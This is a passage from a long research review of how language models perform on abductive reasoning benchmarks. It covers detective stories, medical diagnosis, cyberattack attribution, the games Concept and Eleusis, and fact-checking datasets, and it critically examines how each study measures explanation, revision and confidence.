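which is 88.4% when p is 78.8%. Voting could therefore explain most of the difference, though probably less than this formula suggests, because people tend to go wrong on the same items and a vote can't correct an error that most voters share. Time pressure and the different selection of items may explain some of the rest. In any case, 91.4% is the wrong benchmark for one person working alone.

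Arthur mainly tested whether models work harder on the items that people find harder, measuring people's effort by reaction time and models' effort by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in their written reasoning. Longer items take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of item length before correlating the two measures. The remaining correlation was positive for every model, from 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning length accounts for about 30% of the remaining variation in reaction times, or 35% of the part that isn't noise.

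A single run of a model is noisy too. When Arthur let GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning vary across 25 runs and averaged the results, the model's correlation rose from 0.41 to about 0.55.

Models and people also made similar mistakes. People averaged 82.5% on the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence against simple memorisation, since a model that had memorised the answers would have got nearly all of them right. The same pattern would also be expected if some items have no clearly better answer. People who score about 50% on a two-way choice may be guessing for that reason, rather than because the inference is hard. In the item that Arthur prints, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The official explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance. The rejected one is that Alec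 jumped up in front of everyone, which they would also have had to pass off as part of the act.

### What similar effort says about similar reasoning

If two systems both need more work to explain the same stories, that correlation is weak evidence that they use the same method. A cyclist and a driver both take longer to reach more distant towns, so their journey times correlate even though they travel differently. Similarly, some stories could take more work to explain whatever method a system uses.

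Arthur argues that abduction gives firmer evidence than deduction does. A model may have learned that certain forms of syllogism are hard, and write more when given one without searching for the answer, whereas ART items have no such formal markers. This is reasonable, but it rules out only one shortcut, since a model could still write more whenever a story is unusual. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is also inconclusive. V3's correlation was the lowest of the eight, but not significantly lower than that of DeepSeek-R1, which developers built from V3 by training it to reason. So the study doesn't establish that reasoning training makes a model's effort resemble a person's.

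Two other papers from 2026 give further reasons for caution. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* distinguishes between recognizing that a problem is hard and deciding how long to spend on it. People may give up on a problem that a model keeps working on, even if both recognize it as hard. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* notes that token count is a coarse proxy for the amount of computation, and reports that a model's reasoning budget doesn't change how closely its effort follows people's. Arthur found the same with GPT-OSS-20B, whose correlation was 0.34 on a low effort setting and 0.30 on a high one. The high setting still raised its accuracy on the hardest third of the items from 53.8% to 69.2%, so a model can evidently get better at choosing explanations without distributing its effort more like people do.

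Arthur claims only that people and models may face similar constraints, and says that the results are no reason to trust a model's output more.

### Cases with many clues

An ART item has about 34 words, including both explanations. A file on a real company might contain dozens of documents, most of them irrelevant, and is closer to a detective story. *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) collects 191 such stories, averaging about 1,200 words, from a website where visitors try to name the culprit, usually from four suspects. Random guessing would get about 24% right. Visitors get 47% right on their first attempt, and the ten best solvers get 80–90%.

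When Del and Fishel tested GPT-4 in 2023, it scored 27% answering directly and 38% with chain-of-thought. It scored 83% when they gave it the solution written by each story's author, with the reasoning spelled out, and asked for the culprit again. GPT-4 therefore struggled mostly to work out what the clues meant, rather than to turn a finished argument into an answer. The remaining errors may be due as much to the stories as to GPT-4, since Del and Fishel acknowledge that some of the mysteries may be ill-defined.

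The survey by Salimi and colleagues tests the same models on short and long cases. It also includes murder mysteries from the MuSR dataset, which are long but have only two suspects each. The models answered directly, without chain-of-thought.

| Task | Usual number of options | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 2 | 87.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% |
| MuSR murders | 2 | 68.0% | 60.8% | 92.1% |
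| True Detective | 4 | 39.7% | 42.9% | 47.0% |

Some of the drop on True Detective occurs because guesses are less likely to be right when there are more suspects. The correction for guessing used earlier for ART works for any guessing rate g. If a model's accuracy is a, the share of questions it answers without guessing is (a − g)/(1 − g). For GPT-5.4, this share is 74% on ART, 22% on the MuSR murders and 25% on True Detective. The drop therefore remains after the correction, and it is just as large on MuSR, which has only two options.

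However, people find the MuSR murders about as easy as ART, so GPT-5.4's low score there points to a weakness in the model. True Detective is hard for people too, and GPT-5.4 scored only four points below the average visitor.

*DiagnosisArena* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests medical diagnosis with 1,113 case reports from ten leading journals, each giving the patient's history, examination and test results. The benchmark excludes every case that any of three models solved in either of two attempts, so its scores are a poor measure of ordinary diagnosis. OpenAI's o1 named the right disease in 31.09% of cases when it had to produce the diagnosis itself, and in 61.90% when it chose from a list that included the right answer.

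More recent models have made progress here too. In AbductionBench, the best language models reached 73.3% on True Detective and 74.7% on the multiple-choice version of DiagnosisArena. The True Detective score is far above GPT-4's earlier 38% and the average visitor's 47%, although it comes from a sample of 50 mysteries, all available online. The best current scores on long cases are still about 20 points below the best scores on ART.

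### A system that chooses without writing

Jev, the commercial decision system in AbductionBench, answers a question by choosing from a list and giving each option a probability. TypeSafe AI announced it on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's conference page *Jev CEO* (2026). Salimi and colleagues call it a "non-LLM" system. That label may be misleading, because Databricks' *Diogo Almeida*, a profile of TypeSafe AI's chief executive, describes the company as building "a new class of large language models". TypeSafe AI hasn't published Jev's architecture, so outsiders can say only that its output isn't language.

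Jev scored 86.7% on ART and 88.0% on e-CARE's everyday causes, close to the best language models. It scored far below them on the long cases, with 36.0% on True Detective and 50.7% on DiagnosisArena. Its average over all six single-choice tasks was 62.0%, higher than each of the four small language models answering directly (48.3–59.3%) and lower than each of the four larger ones (64.7–74.5%).

Salimi and colleagues conclude that choosing between explanations of a few facts and weighing many clues in a long case place different demands on a system. Jev's scores fit that conclusion and show that a system can do well on ART without writing out any reasoning. They don't explain why Jev struggles with long cases, which could equally be due to the lack of written reasoning, the size of the model or the kind of text it learned from. Salimi and colleagues also recorded only Jev's choices, so their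 results don't show whether its probabilities were low when it was wrong. An analyst would need to know that before using such a system to decide when to abstain.

### How wrong choices develop in written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can look for the point where it goes wrong. Salimi and colleagues had AbductionBench's judge model split each reasoning trace into steps and score them on thirteen features. The traces came from both generation and selection tasks. The table gives averages for Gemini-3.8-Flash, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.6-Luna.

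| Feature of the trace | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that move towards the right answer | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Share of steps that consider the right answer | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Share of the observations used | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| How fully the trace compares the candidates | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| How far it argues from evidence to explanation | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| How far through it first considers its final answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |

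The correct hypothesis gets much less attention in failed traces. But the first two rows partly repeat the result, as Salimi and colleagues acknowledge, because the judge scored them against the right answer. Suppose a model writes four steps and names its chosen culprit only in the last. A quarter of the steps consider the right answer if the choice is correct, but the share might be zero if it is wrong, even though the two traces could be equally careful.

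The next two rows don't have this problem, and their gaps are much smaller. Models that choose correctly use somewhat more of the evidence and compare the candidates somewhat more fully. The last two rows show almost no gap, so an analyst shouldn't be reassured just because a model lists the evidence first and gives its verdict last.

Unresolved contradictions appear to be an early sign that a trace will end in a wrong answer. The judge counted a step as an unresolved contradiction if a later step conflicted with it and the model never dealt with the conflict. In all eight language models, these were more common in wrong traces from the first steps, before the model had settled on an answer. This measure doesn't depend on the right answer, but it may depend on the length of the trace. Longer traces were less accurate on average, and they have more later steps that could conflict with an early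 one.

On short inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1% when it wrote eight. The difficulty of the items, rather than the extra steps, may explain this gap. Arthur's results suggest that models write more about harder items, and harder items produce more errors however much a model writes.

One of the True Detective mysteries concerns a stolen book. In a wrong trace, GPT-5.6-Luna first accuses Rusty, who was fond of the book, and soon treats a note left in chapter 16 as proof because Rusty knew that the chapter mattered. It then interprets everything else to fit his guilt. In a correct trace for the same story, the model points out that only Uncle Ezra controlled the hiding place and that he had already staged one fake theft. In the wrong trace, the model also mentions Ezra's trick but dismisses it. A model could make the same mistake with Firm A's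 file by giving too much weight to the chief executive's complaint and interpreting the bland website as a cover for opposition.

Not every wrong choice follows this pattern. In another mystery, someone stabbed a customer in a department store's fitting room. The victim was alive at 10:36, and Justin Tanner entered the fitting room at 10:45 and left the department at 11:04 without buying anything. GPT-5.6-Luna worked this out and called him "a likely suspect". It then considered the other suspects without ruling any out, wrote that it needed to check the security footage, and answered "Ed Puckett", who had left the fitting room before 10:36. Gemini-3.8-Flash did the reverse in a MuSR murder, ending its reasoning with doubts about the wrong suspect and then naming the right one. In both cases, someone who read only the reasoning would have predicted the model's answer incorrectly.

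## Revising an explanation and seeking more evidence

The detective stories gave the models every clue at once. An analyst's file on Firm A grows over weeks, and a late document can count against an explanation the analyst has already accepted. Testing whether a model will give up its first explanation requires presenting the evidence in stages, because a model given a single prompt answers only once.

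For two rival hypotheses, Bayes' rule has a convenient form. Each new piece of evidence E changes the odds as follows:

new odds of H₁ against H₂ = old odds × P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Firm A opposes the law" and "Firm A only wants a lower fee" start out equally probable. The analyst first learns of the association's lobbying, which is twice as likely if the firm opposes the law, so the odds become 2 to 1 for opposition. The analyst then finds a letter in which the firm offers to support the law if the fee is halved. If that letter is ten times as likely from a firm that only wants a lower fee, the odds of opposition become 2 × 1/10 = 1/5, or 5 to 1 that the firm only wants a lower fee. The analyst should switch to that explanation, and would have reached the same odds by reading the letter first.

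Anchoring means giving a first hypothesis more weight than the evidence warrants, so that later evidence fails to overturn it. An anchored analyst might judge a firm that wants a lower fee only twice as likely to write the letter, and would end up at even odds. But keeping a first explanation is often correct. If the second document had been a press release that fit both hypotheses equally well, the odds should have stayed at 2 to 1. A model that never changes its answer may therefore be anchored, or it may have received no evidence that warranted a change.

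### Naming the group behind a cyberattack

Security analysts try to identify the hacking group behind an attack from the group's tools and targets. Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025), in *AthenaBench*, turned this into a test for language models. They had GPT-5 rewrite public reports on known groups as lists of facts, with each group's name replaced by "they", and checked by hand for details that gave the answer away. In one example, the attackers control their malware through Google Sheets and Google Drive and use malware families called VOLDEMORT and TOUGHPROGRESS, and the correct answer is APT41.

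Alam and colleagues gave models all the facts at once. In AbductionBench, Salimi and colleagues adapted 57 attribution cases, covering 39 groups, so that the facts arrive in stages. Each case has 15 to 25 items of evidence, which the model receives over four to six turns, usually four items at a time. The items follow the order of the source, starting with the group's profile and motivation, then its techniques and past incidents. After every turn the model names one group. It can see all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers, but it can't ask for anything or stop early. A judge model marks the answers because many groups have several names (Sednit is also called APT28).

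Eight models each worked through 50 cases, for a total of 400 episodes. In 314 of these (78.5%), the model named the same group at every turn. Seven episodes began with a wrong answer and ended with a right one, and two did the reverse.

| | Last answer right | Last answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 72 | 2 |
| First answer wrong | 7 | 319 |

The models started with the wrong name in 326 episodes and recovered in about 2% of them. In 314 episodes, the model never changed its answer. At most 72 of those answers could have been right, so the model gave the same wrong name throughout at least 242 episodes.

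Only two models improved. Gemini-3.8-Flash rose from 40% on the first turn to 44% on the last, and GPT-5.6-Luna rose from 24% to 30%. The other six scored the same on both turns, from 26% for Gemma-4-31B down to zero for Qwen-3.5-2B. Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer in 48% of its episodes but never named the right group, so willingness to change an answer isn't enough to improve accuracy.

### Anchored, already certain or ignorant

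Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence, but their results also fit two other interpretations.

The early evidence may have been decisive, because each case opens with a profile of the group, which could identify the group before the technical details arrive. This is a good explanation of the 72 episodes that were right at both the start and the end, where there was usually nothing to revise. It explains the 319 that were wrong at both points only if the opening items pointed firmly to the wrong group and nothing later corrected the mistake.

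Missing knowledge explains those cases better. A quiz contestant who has never heard of the composer Salieri may answer "Mozart" after both the first clue and the tenth without being stubborn. Similarly, the name TOUGHPROGRESS helps a model only if it has learned which group uses it. Otherwise, the model has no better candidate to switch to, however much evidence it receives.

The original test gives this reading some support. With all the evidence in one prompt, GPT-5 named the right hacking group in 39% of cases, GPT-4o in 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 31%. These scores are low even though the models had no early answer to anchor on. When Alam and colleagues let GPT-5 search the web, its score rose by 24 points to 63%. Searching supplies facts about hacking groups, so GPT-5 had probably lacked facts it needed. Some of the gain may have come from finding the original reports. Alam and colleagues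 reworded the cases to make that harder, but the printed example still includes searchable malware names and web addresses.

Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 44% with staged evidence, higher than GPT-5's 39% with all the evidence at once. The models, cases and marking all differ, so this comparison doesn't show that staging is harmless, but nobody has yet shown that it is harmful on this task. One could test this by giving the same model the same case in one prompt, in stages, and in stages with the order reversed. An anchored model's answer would depend on the order, whereas a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would do badly every time. Hiding the model's earlier answers would also help, because a model may repeat a name just for consistency with what it has already written. Salimi and colleagues report none of these controls, and they ran the models with built-in reasoning off or at its minimum.

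The 78.5% figure therefore shows that models rarely revised, but not how often they should have. It is also of little use for judging the Firm A case. If the letter about the fee is in the file, an analyst's model can use it without already knowing about Firm A, so a lack of prior knowledge would be a poor reason to ignore the letter.

### Guessing from another player's clues

The board game Concept needs only everyday knowledge. One player, the clue-giver, thinks of a word or phrase and marks some of the 118 icons on a board. The others guess, and learn only whether each guess is right. For the Eiffel Tower, the clue-giver might mark "building" and add "metal", then mark "flag" and add "blue", "white" and "red". The colours describe the flag, so the clues mean a metal building in France. The clue-giver can add or remove clues after a wrong guess.

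Gevers and Daelemans (2025), in *Do You Get the Hint?*, collected 100 English-language games from a website, with 1,103 usable rounds, and had seven models guess from the clues people had given. In the static version, a model saw the final clues and had ten guesses, with its wrong guesses added to the prompt. In the dynamic version, it saw the clues in the same stages as the human players had. At each stage, it made as many guesses as the players had and also saw the players' wrong guesses.

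The table covers the 818 rounds in which the first and most important clue was still on the board at the end. People found the answer in 93.4% of these.

| Model | All clues at once | Clues in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38.6% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35.0% | 26.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.3% | 24.9% |
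| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.2% | 24.3% |

No model exceeded 40%, which Gevers and Daelemans still gave as their main result when the study appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. People succeeded in 92% of the 1,103 rounds, but the gap of more than 50 points exaggerates the models' weakness because people had unlimited guesses. Within ten guesses, people succeeded in only 63% of rounds, while the best model, which was limited to ten, scored 34.7%. That still leaves a gap of 28 points, and people reached 63% while some of the clues were still missing.

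The test conditions also made the task harder. Six of the seven models had to answer within ten tokens, with no room to reason. GPT-OSS-120B could reason, but it had only 1,000 tokens and sometimes ran out before answering. Synonyms counted as wrong. All seven models date from August 2025 or earlier, so the study can't show how a current model with a normal reasoning budget would do.

Every model scored 6 to 12 points lower when the clues came in stages. Gevers and Daelemans had expected the opposite, since the staged version contains more information. They suggest that models have trouble working out why the clue-giver chose or changed a clue. If someone guesses "Arc de Triomphe" and the clue-giver then adds "metal", a good guesser considers why the clue-giver added it at that point and infers that the building isn't made of stone.

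This explanation is plausible, but Gevers and Daelemans never measured the reading of intentions separately. Models also usually had fewer guesses in the staged version than in the static one, because people needed fewer than ten for most words. This difference could account for much of the drop.

The guesses themselves are better evidence of a failure to revise. Models often repeated an answer that the prompt had already listed as wrong. Missing knowledge can't explain that, because any untried guess has a better chance than one that has already failed. Some models also guessed things that weren't buildings when the first clue was "building". When a model and the human players both found the answer, the model needed fewer guesses, so its first ideas were often good, but people were better at recovering from bad ones.

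Knowledge still matters in Concept. In French, Dutch and Spanish, people found about 95% of the answers in complete rounds, while the best models scored 24.6%, 24.4% and 33.5% respectively when given all the clues at once.

### Choosing what to ask

In the cases so far, the model has been given its evidence. An analyst can also look for more, for instance by searching for Firm A's letters to legislators instead of reading a tenth article about costs. Five of AbductionBench's datasets test this. In four, the model acts as a doctor and questions a patient or orders tests before giving a diagnosis. In the fifth, Cloud-OpsBench, it uses diagnostic tools to find a fault in a cloud computing system. GPT-4o mini plays the patient or examiner in three of the medical datasets, while the other two datasets supply recorded answers and tool outputs.

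The scores were low. The highest was 58%, by Gemini-3.8-Flash on VivaBench, a set of simulated oral examinations for doctors. On Cloud-OpsBench, where the model must name both the fault type and the faulty component, no model scored above 10% and four scored zero.

Salimi and colleagues also used a judge model to label whether each question or test was relevant to the right answer. For every model, the share of relevant actions fell as episodes went on. For Gemini-3.8-Flash it fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last step measured, for Gemma-4-31B from 46% to 24%, and for GPT-5.6-Luna from 37% to 18%. The Qwen models started at 30% or less and ended below 10%. Gemini and the Gemma models usually answered within about eight turns, whereas GPT-5.6-Luna and the Qwen models continued for 16 to 19 turns and asked few relevant questions near the end.

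The share of relevant questions could fall at later steps even if models don't run out of good questions, because easy cases end early and the later steps come mostly from hard ones. Suppose that half of all cases are easy, and that a model solves these within four steps, with 75% of its questions relevant. The other half are hard and last at least ten steps, with only 25% of its questions relevant. The overall share would fall from 50% at the first step to 25% at the tenth, although the model's questions never got worse in any single case. These invented figures nearly reproduce Gemini-3.8-Flash's decline. Salimi and colleagues also warn that part of the decline reflects which episodes are still running.

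The first question doesn't have this problem, because every episode has one. Only 35% of episodes began with a relevant action. Models reached the right answer in 39.7% of those and in 16.6% of the rest, and all eight models did better when they began with a relevant action. This doesn't prove that a good first question causes a good diagnosis, because both are more likely when the case is easy or the model has more medical knowledge.

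The judge also defines relevance narrowly. It has the right answer and rates an action by whether it moved the investigation towards that answer. A doctor learns something useful by ruling out a dangerous disease, but the judge might well mark the test as irrelevant. Similarly, a search that finds no sign of Firm A arguing for a lower fee would be informative.

### Knowing when to commit

A model that gathers its own evidence also has to decide when it has enough. Louapre (2026) studied this decision in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, using a single-player version of the card game Eleusis. A secret rule determines which cards the game accepts. If colours must alternate, for example, the game accepts a jack of hearts after a five of spades but rejects a ten of clubs. On each of up to 30 turns, the model plays a card, writes down its best current hypothesis about the rule, rates its confidence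 from 0 to 10 and chooses whether to make a formal guess. If it guesses, a program tests whether the guessed rule and the true one would accept the same cards from that point on.

The score for a solved round is

(31 − turns taken) − 2 × wrong guesses.

Waiting one more turn therefore costs a point and a wrong guess costs two. If p is the probability that the model's rule is right, guessing now instead of a turn later gains one point with probability p and loses two with probability 1 − p. This is worth doing when

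p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/3.

Louapre's first version from February 2026 covered 12 model configurations, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, averaging 17.0 points. Hugging Face later extended the results to 15 configurations. Gemini 3 Pro Preview now leads with 17.3, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 (16.2). Newer models have since replaced most of these.

GPT-5.2 Pro found the most rules, solving 97% of its rounds, but came only fifth because it waited an average of 4.6 turns to guess after it had the right rule. It lost only about a quarter of a point per round to wrong guesses, so it would have scored higher by guessing sooner. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 had the opposite fault and lost points through frequent wrong guesses.

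Most models were far too confident. When they stated 80% confidence, their rule was often right only about 20% of the time. But this figure counts turns, so a wrong rule held for ten turns counts as ten errors, while a right rule guessed immediately counts as one success. A new rule stated with 80% confidence is probably right more than 20% of the time. Most models also partly compensated for their overconfidence by guessing only when their stated confidence was at least 80%.

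Models appear to revise their explanations better in Eleusis than in AthenaBench or Concept. A model can hardly know the rule after one or two cards, so one that solves 97% of its rounds must regularly drop wrong early guesses. The models had reasoning switched on, needed no specialist knowledge and got an unambiguous answer to every card, but they still solved some rules far less often than others. In the first version, the success rate was 100% for "only red cards" and 8% for a rule under which cards come in pairs of equal rank.

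In one attempt at that last rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that ranks come in pairs, but it also wrongly believed that spades and diamonds had to alternate. Every accepted card fitted both ideas. Playing something like a seven of hearts after a seven of spades would have tested the second idea, but the model never did so in 23 cards, though it may not have held a suitable card. People often look for evidence that would confirm their hypothesis and neglect evidence that could refute it. Louapre didn't measure whether models do the same, and he had no human players for comparison.

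The threshold of 2/3 depends on the game's scoring. If the penalty is c for a wrong answer and d for a delay, committing is worthwhile only when the probability p that the answer is right is greater than c/(c + d). Publishing a false claim about Firm A's position may do much more harm than publishing a day late. If it does 19 times as much, an analyst should wait until the claim is 95% likely to be true. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether the probability is that high, at least for most of the models that played Eleusis.

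## Whether abduction is harder for models than deduction

An analyst might ask a language model whether the law would apply to Firm A and whether the firm opposes it. If the law would require every company in the industry to hold a licence, and Firm A is in the industry, the model can deduce the first answer. It has to infer the second by abduction. If models are much worse at abduction, the analyst should trust the first answer more. Several groups of researchers have compared the two kinds of reasoning, and most found abduction harder for models, but one found it easier.

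### Real claims with partial evidence

*Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called RECV, which contains 1,500 claims, each paired with evidence. The model judges whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. The pairs come in equal numbers from three existing datasets: VitaminC, which draws on Wikipedia; CLIMATE-FEVER, which pairs online claims about the climate with Wikipedia passages; and PHEMEPlus, which pairs social media rumours with news articles.

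Nine doctoral students divided up the claim-evidence pairs and labelled each one by the reasoning it needs. A pair is deductive if the verdict follows directly from the evidence. In one example, the claim is that 148 passengers and crew were on a Germanwings flight that crashed in the Alps, but the evidence lists 144 passengers and six crew, a total of 150. A pair is abductive if the evidence is partial and the verdict is only the most plausible one.

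Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each judged the pairs with five kinds of prompt. The table gives the average error rates that Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Deductive pairs | Abductive pairs | Error on deductive pairs | Error on abductive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 471 | 29 | 10.3% | 32.0% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 398 | 102 | 15.6% | 48.6% |
| PHEMEPlus | 464 | 36 | 20.1% | 44.7% |

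The published CLIMATE-FEVER averages look too high. The fifteen individual results for that dataset give average error rates of 13.6% on deductive pairs and 42.5% on abductive pairs. The published deductive average of 15.6% matches the average of only the nine results in which the model wrote a rationale before its verdict. With either set of averages, the error rate is about three times as high on abductive pairs.

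Asking for a rationale often made abductive verdicts worse. Across the three models and three datasets, 18 comparisons differ only in whether the prompt asked for one. The rationale raised the abductive error rate in 14 of them, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in one. Many of these changes involve very few pairs, since a single pair shifts the error rate by almost three points on PHEMEPlus and more than three on VitaminC. On CLIMATE-FEVER, however, the rate rose in all six comparisons, by between 7.8 and 26.5 points. The largest rise was for GPT-4 without worked examples, from 20.6% to 47.1%. Deductive errors on CLIMATE-FEVER also rose in all six, but by at most 6.3 points.

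Written reasoning has mixed effects on newer models too. In AbductionBench, Salimi and colleagues found that it helped models derive an explanation by chaining evidence together, but often made them worse at coming up with explanations freely.

### How much 167 pairs can show

Only 167 of the 1,500 pairs are abductive, although Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues deliberately searched for claims that were likely to need abduction. If a model errs on a share p of n pairs, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is

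p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The error rate on the 36 abductive pairs in PHEMEPlus is 45%, with an interval of about 29% to 61%. The interval for the deductive pairs in the same dataset is about 16% to 24%. The abductive and deductive intervals don't overlap on the other datasets either, though they come close on VitaminC. The gap is therefore probably not due to chance in which pairs the researchers picked, but its size is still very uncertain.

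The labels are a bigger concern. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement was 0.75 for VitaminC, 0.67 for PHEMEPlus and 0.56 for CLIMATE-FEVER. If they were choosing between two labels, 0.56 means that two annotators disagreed on about 22% of the CLIMATE-FEVER pairs, while only 20% of those pairs were ultimately labelled abductive.

Some of the official verdicts are doubtful too. One claim is that Peking University is in a unitary sovereign state in East Asia, and the evidence is that the university is in Beijing. The official verdict is that the evidence refutes the claim, and Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues count every model's answer of "supports" as an error. But Beijing is the capital of China, a unitary state in East Asia, so the models' answer looks better than the official one.

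The abductive verdicts are also lopsided. In CLIMATE-FEVER, 88 of the 102 abductive claims have the official verdict "supported", so a program that always answered "supports" would be wrong only 13.7% of the time. No model did that well under any prompt. On PHEMEPlus, the same program would be wrong 38.9% of the time, which matches the best model's result. When prompted to think step by step, GPT-4 made 59 errors on the abductive CLIMATE-FEVER claims, and at least 45 of those must have been on claims with the verdict "supported". It probably treated the evidence as insufficient and answered "refutes".

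### Pluto, Neptune and the missing third answer

One CLIMATE-FEVER pair shows why a model might do that. The claim is that Pluto's climate change over the last 14 years is likely a seasonal event. The evidence is about Neptune, whose long orbit gives it forty-year seasons. The official verdict is that the evidence supports the claim, because Pluto is near Neptune and so probably has similar seasons.

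This inference is weak because Neptune is a giant planet and Pluto is a small icy body, and even if both have seasons, something else could have caused this particular change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claim starts at even odds and the Neptune passage is 1.2 times more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds become 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 55%. A model that must choose between "supports" and "refutes" should choose "supports", since nothing in the passage counts against the claim, but a model that is free to abstain should do so.

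RECV has no such option. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues left out every claim that the source datasets marked "unverified", because they considered recognising missing or contradictory evidence a deductive task. A model that answers "refutes" about Pluto is wrong, because a lack of proof is not a refutation. But the model may have been rightly cautious and had no way to answer "unverified", and RECV can't distinguish that from an inability to infer. The difference matters for Firm A, where an analyst would want the model to hold back. Concluding that the firm opposes the law because a similar firm does would be much like concluding that Pluto has seasons because Neptune does.

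Nobody appears to have rerun RECV on 2026 models. The closest comparison is an AbductionBench task that draws on CLIMATE-FEVER, where current models averaged about 60% when choosing a single answer. Their scores are not clearly better than the older models' results on the abductive pairs, but the items and answer options may differ, and AbductionBench has no matching deductive task.

### The same premises with opposite answers

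*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison. Each question gives a rule and an observation, such as "All things that are sold at the shop are waterproof" and "These shoes are waterproof". The model picks one of three answers: the shoes come from the shop, they don't, or "neither".

If the rule is "All things that are sold at the shop are waterproof" and the shoes are waterproof, the right answer in the abduction task is that the shoes are sold at the shop, because that would explain why they are waterproof. The right answer in the deduction task is "neither", because waterproof shoes could come from anywhere. If the rule is reversed to "All things that are waterproof are sold at the shop", the right answer for deduction is that the shoes are sold there, because this follows from the rule. The right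 answer for abduction is then "neither", because being sold at the shop doesn't explain why the shoes are waterproof.

In all eight of the study's patterns, when one task has a definite answer, the answer to the other is "neither". A model that treated every question as deduction would score 100% on the deduction task and zero on the abduction task, so the scores depend heavily on whether the model correctly identifies the task.

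The study covers only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3, which newer models have long since replaced. All four scored lower on abduction than on deduction, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The table breaks down GPT-4's results without examples.

| Type of question | Abduction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Definite answer (108 questions) | 83.3% | 100% |
| "Neither" is right (108 questions) | 0% | 44.4% |
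| All 216 questions | 41.7% | 72.2% |

GPT-4 usually found the explanation when there was one. Its abduction score is low mainly because it answered "neither" to only nine of 216 questions. When a deductive conclusion was available, GPT-4 gave it 95% of the time, even though the prompt asked for an explanation. Abe and colleagues limited answers to ten tokens, so the models had no room to reason in writing.

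Eight worked examples raised GPT-4's deduction score to 95.8% but lowered its abduction score to 28.7%. However, they raised Llama 3 70B's abduction score from 37.0% to 75.5%, not far below its 84.7% on deduction. So at least one older model could learn most of the abduction task from a few examples.

Abe and colleagues also looked for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable. Some of their rules agree with common sense ("All people that had a fun time are smiling") and others clash with it ("All things that are made in the sweet restaurant are spicy"). In the abduction task, every model scored lower on the unbelievable rules, with or without examples. GPT-4 without examples scored 47.0% on believable rules and 34.8% on unbelievable ones. In the deduction task, scores were lower on unbelievable rules in six of the eight comparisons and equal in two.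 Each group has only 66 questions, so the individual gaps are uncertain, but their direction is consistent. A model with the same bias might reject the conclusion that an established company wants stricter regulation, even when the evidence for it is good.

### How definitions reverse the ranking

In contrast, *Towards LogiGLUE* (2023) ranks abduction as easier for language models than deduction or induction. GPT-4 scored 98.8% on abduction and a reported average of 73.6% on deduction. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B also did better on abduction.

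But the abduction score comes from one synthetic dataset, AbductionRules, while the deduction score is an average over eight datasets. GPT-4's scores on those eight ranged from 52.5% to 97.4%, so a different choice of deduction dataset would have made the two scores almost equal.

AbductionRules also tests an unusual kind of abduction. In an invented example of the same type, anyone who is strong and kind is popular, Anne is strong, and the model must explain why Anne is popular. It can work backwards through the rule to find the missing condition, which is that she is kind. It needs no knowledge of people and has no rival explanations to weigh. A model with under a billion parameters scored 96.1% on this dataset after training that included similar puzzles about animals, which suggests that the pattern is easy to learn.

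A small change to this format makes the task much harder. In ProofWriter, the model also has to find missing facts, but it must list every fact that would by itself complete the proof. In their April 2026 survey, Salimi and colleagues found that models nearly saturated AbductionRules, whereas the best score on ProofWriter was 21.5%. Whether abduction looks easy or very hard therefore depends on which dataset is used to measure it.

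Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Logic*, use yet another definition of abduction. They generate puzzles in propositional logic and rewrite them as short passages about subjects such as health or religion. Logical rules determine whether the answer to each puzzle is "true", "false" or "N/A", so even the puzzles they call abductive have a definite answer rather than a merely plausible one. The wording also affects the scores. Stronger models tended to do better on the abstract versions, while smaller ones relied on the context.

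The survey also pools results from three earlier papers, with a median accuracy of 80.0% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. One of the three is the RECV study, so the pooled figures are only partly new evidence that abduction is harder. The task formats also differ. In some of the deduction datasets the model gives a verdict of true or false, which it can often guess, while in some of the abduction datasets it has to write an explanation. The models are old, including Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Salimi and colleagues urge caution because few experiments have tested the same models on different kinds of reasoning under the same conditions.

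Whether abduction is harder than deduction for models probably depends on the task. Models do well when the rules determine the missing fact. They do worse when they have to weigh partial evidence or recognise that none of the available explanations is good, as Firm A's file requires.

### What high fact-checking scores measure

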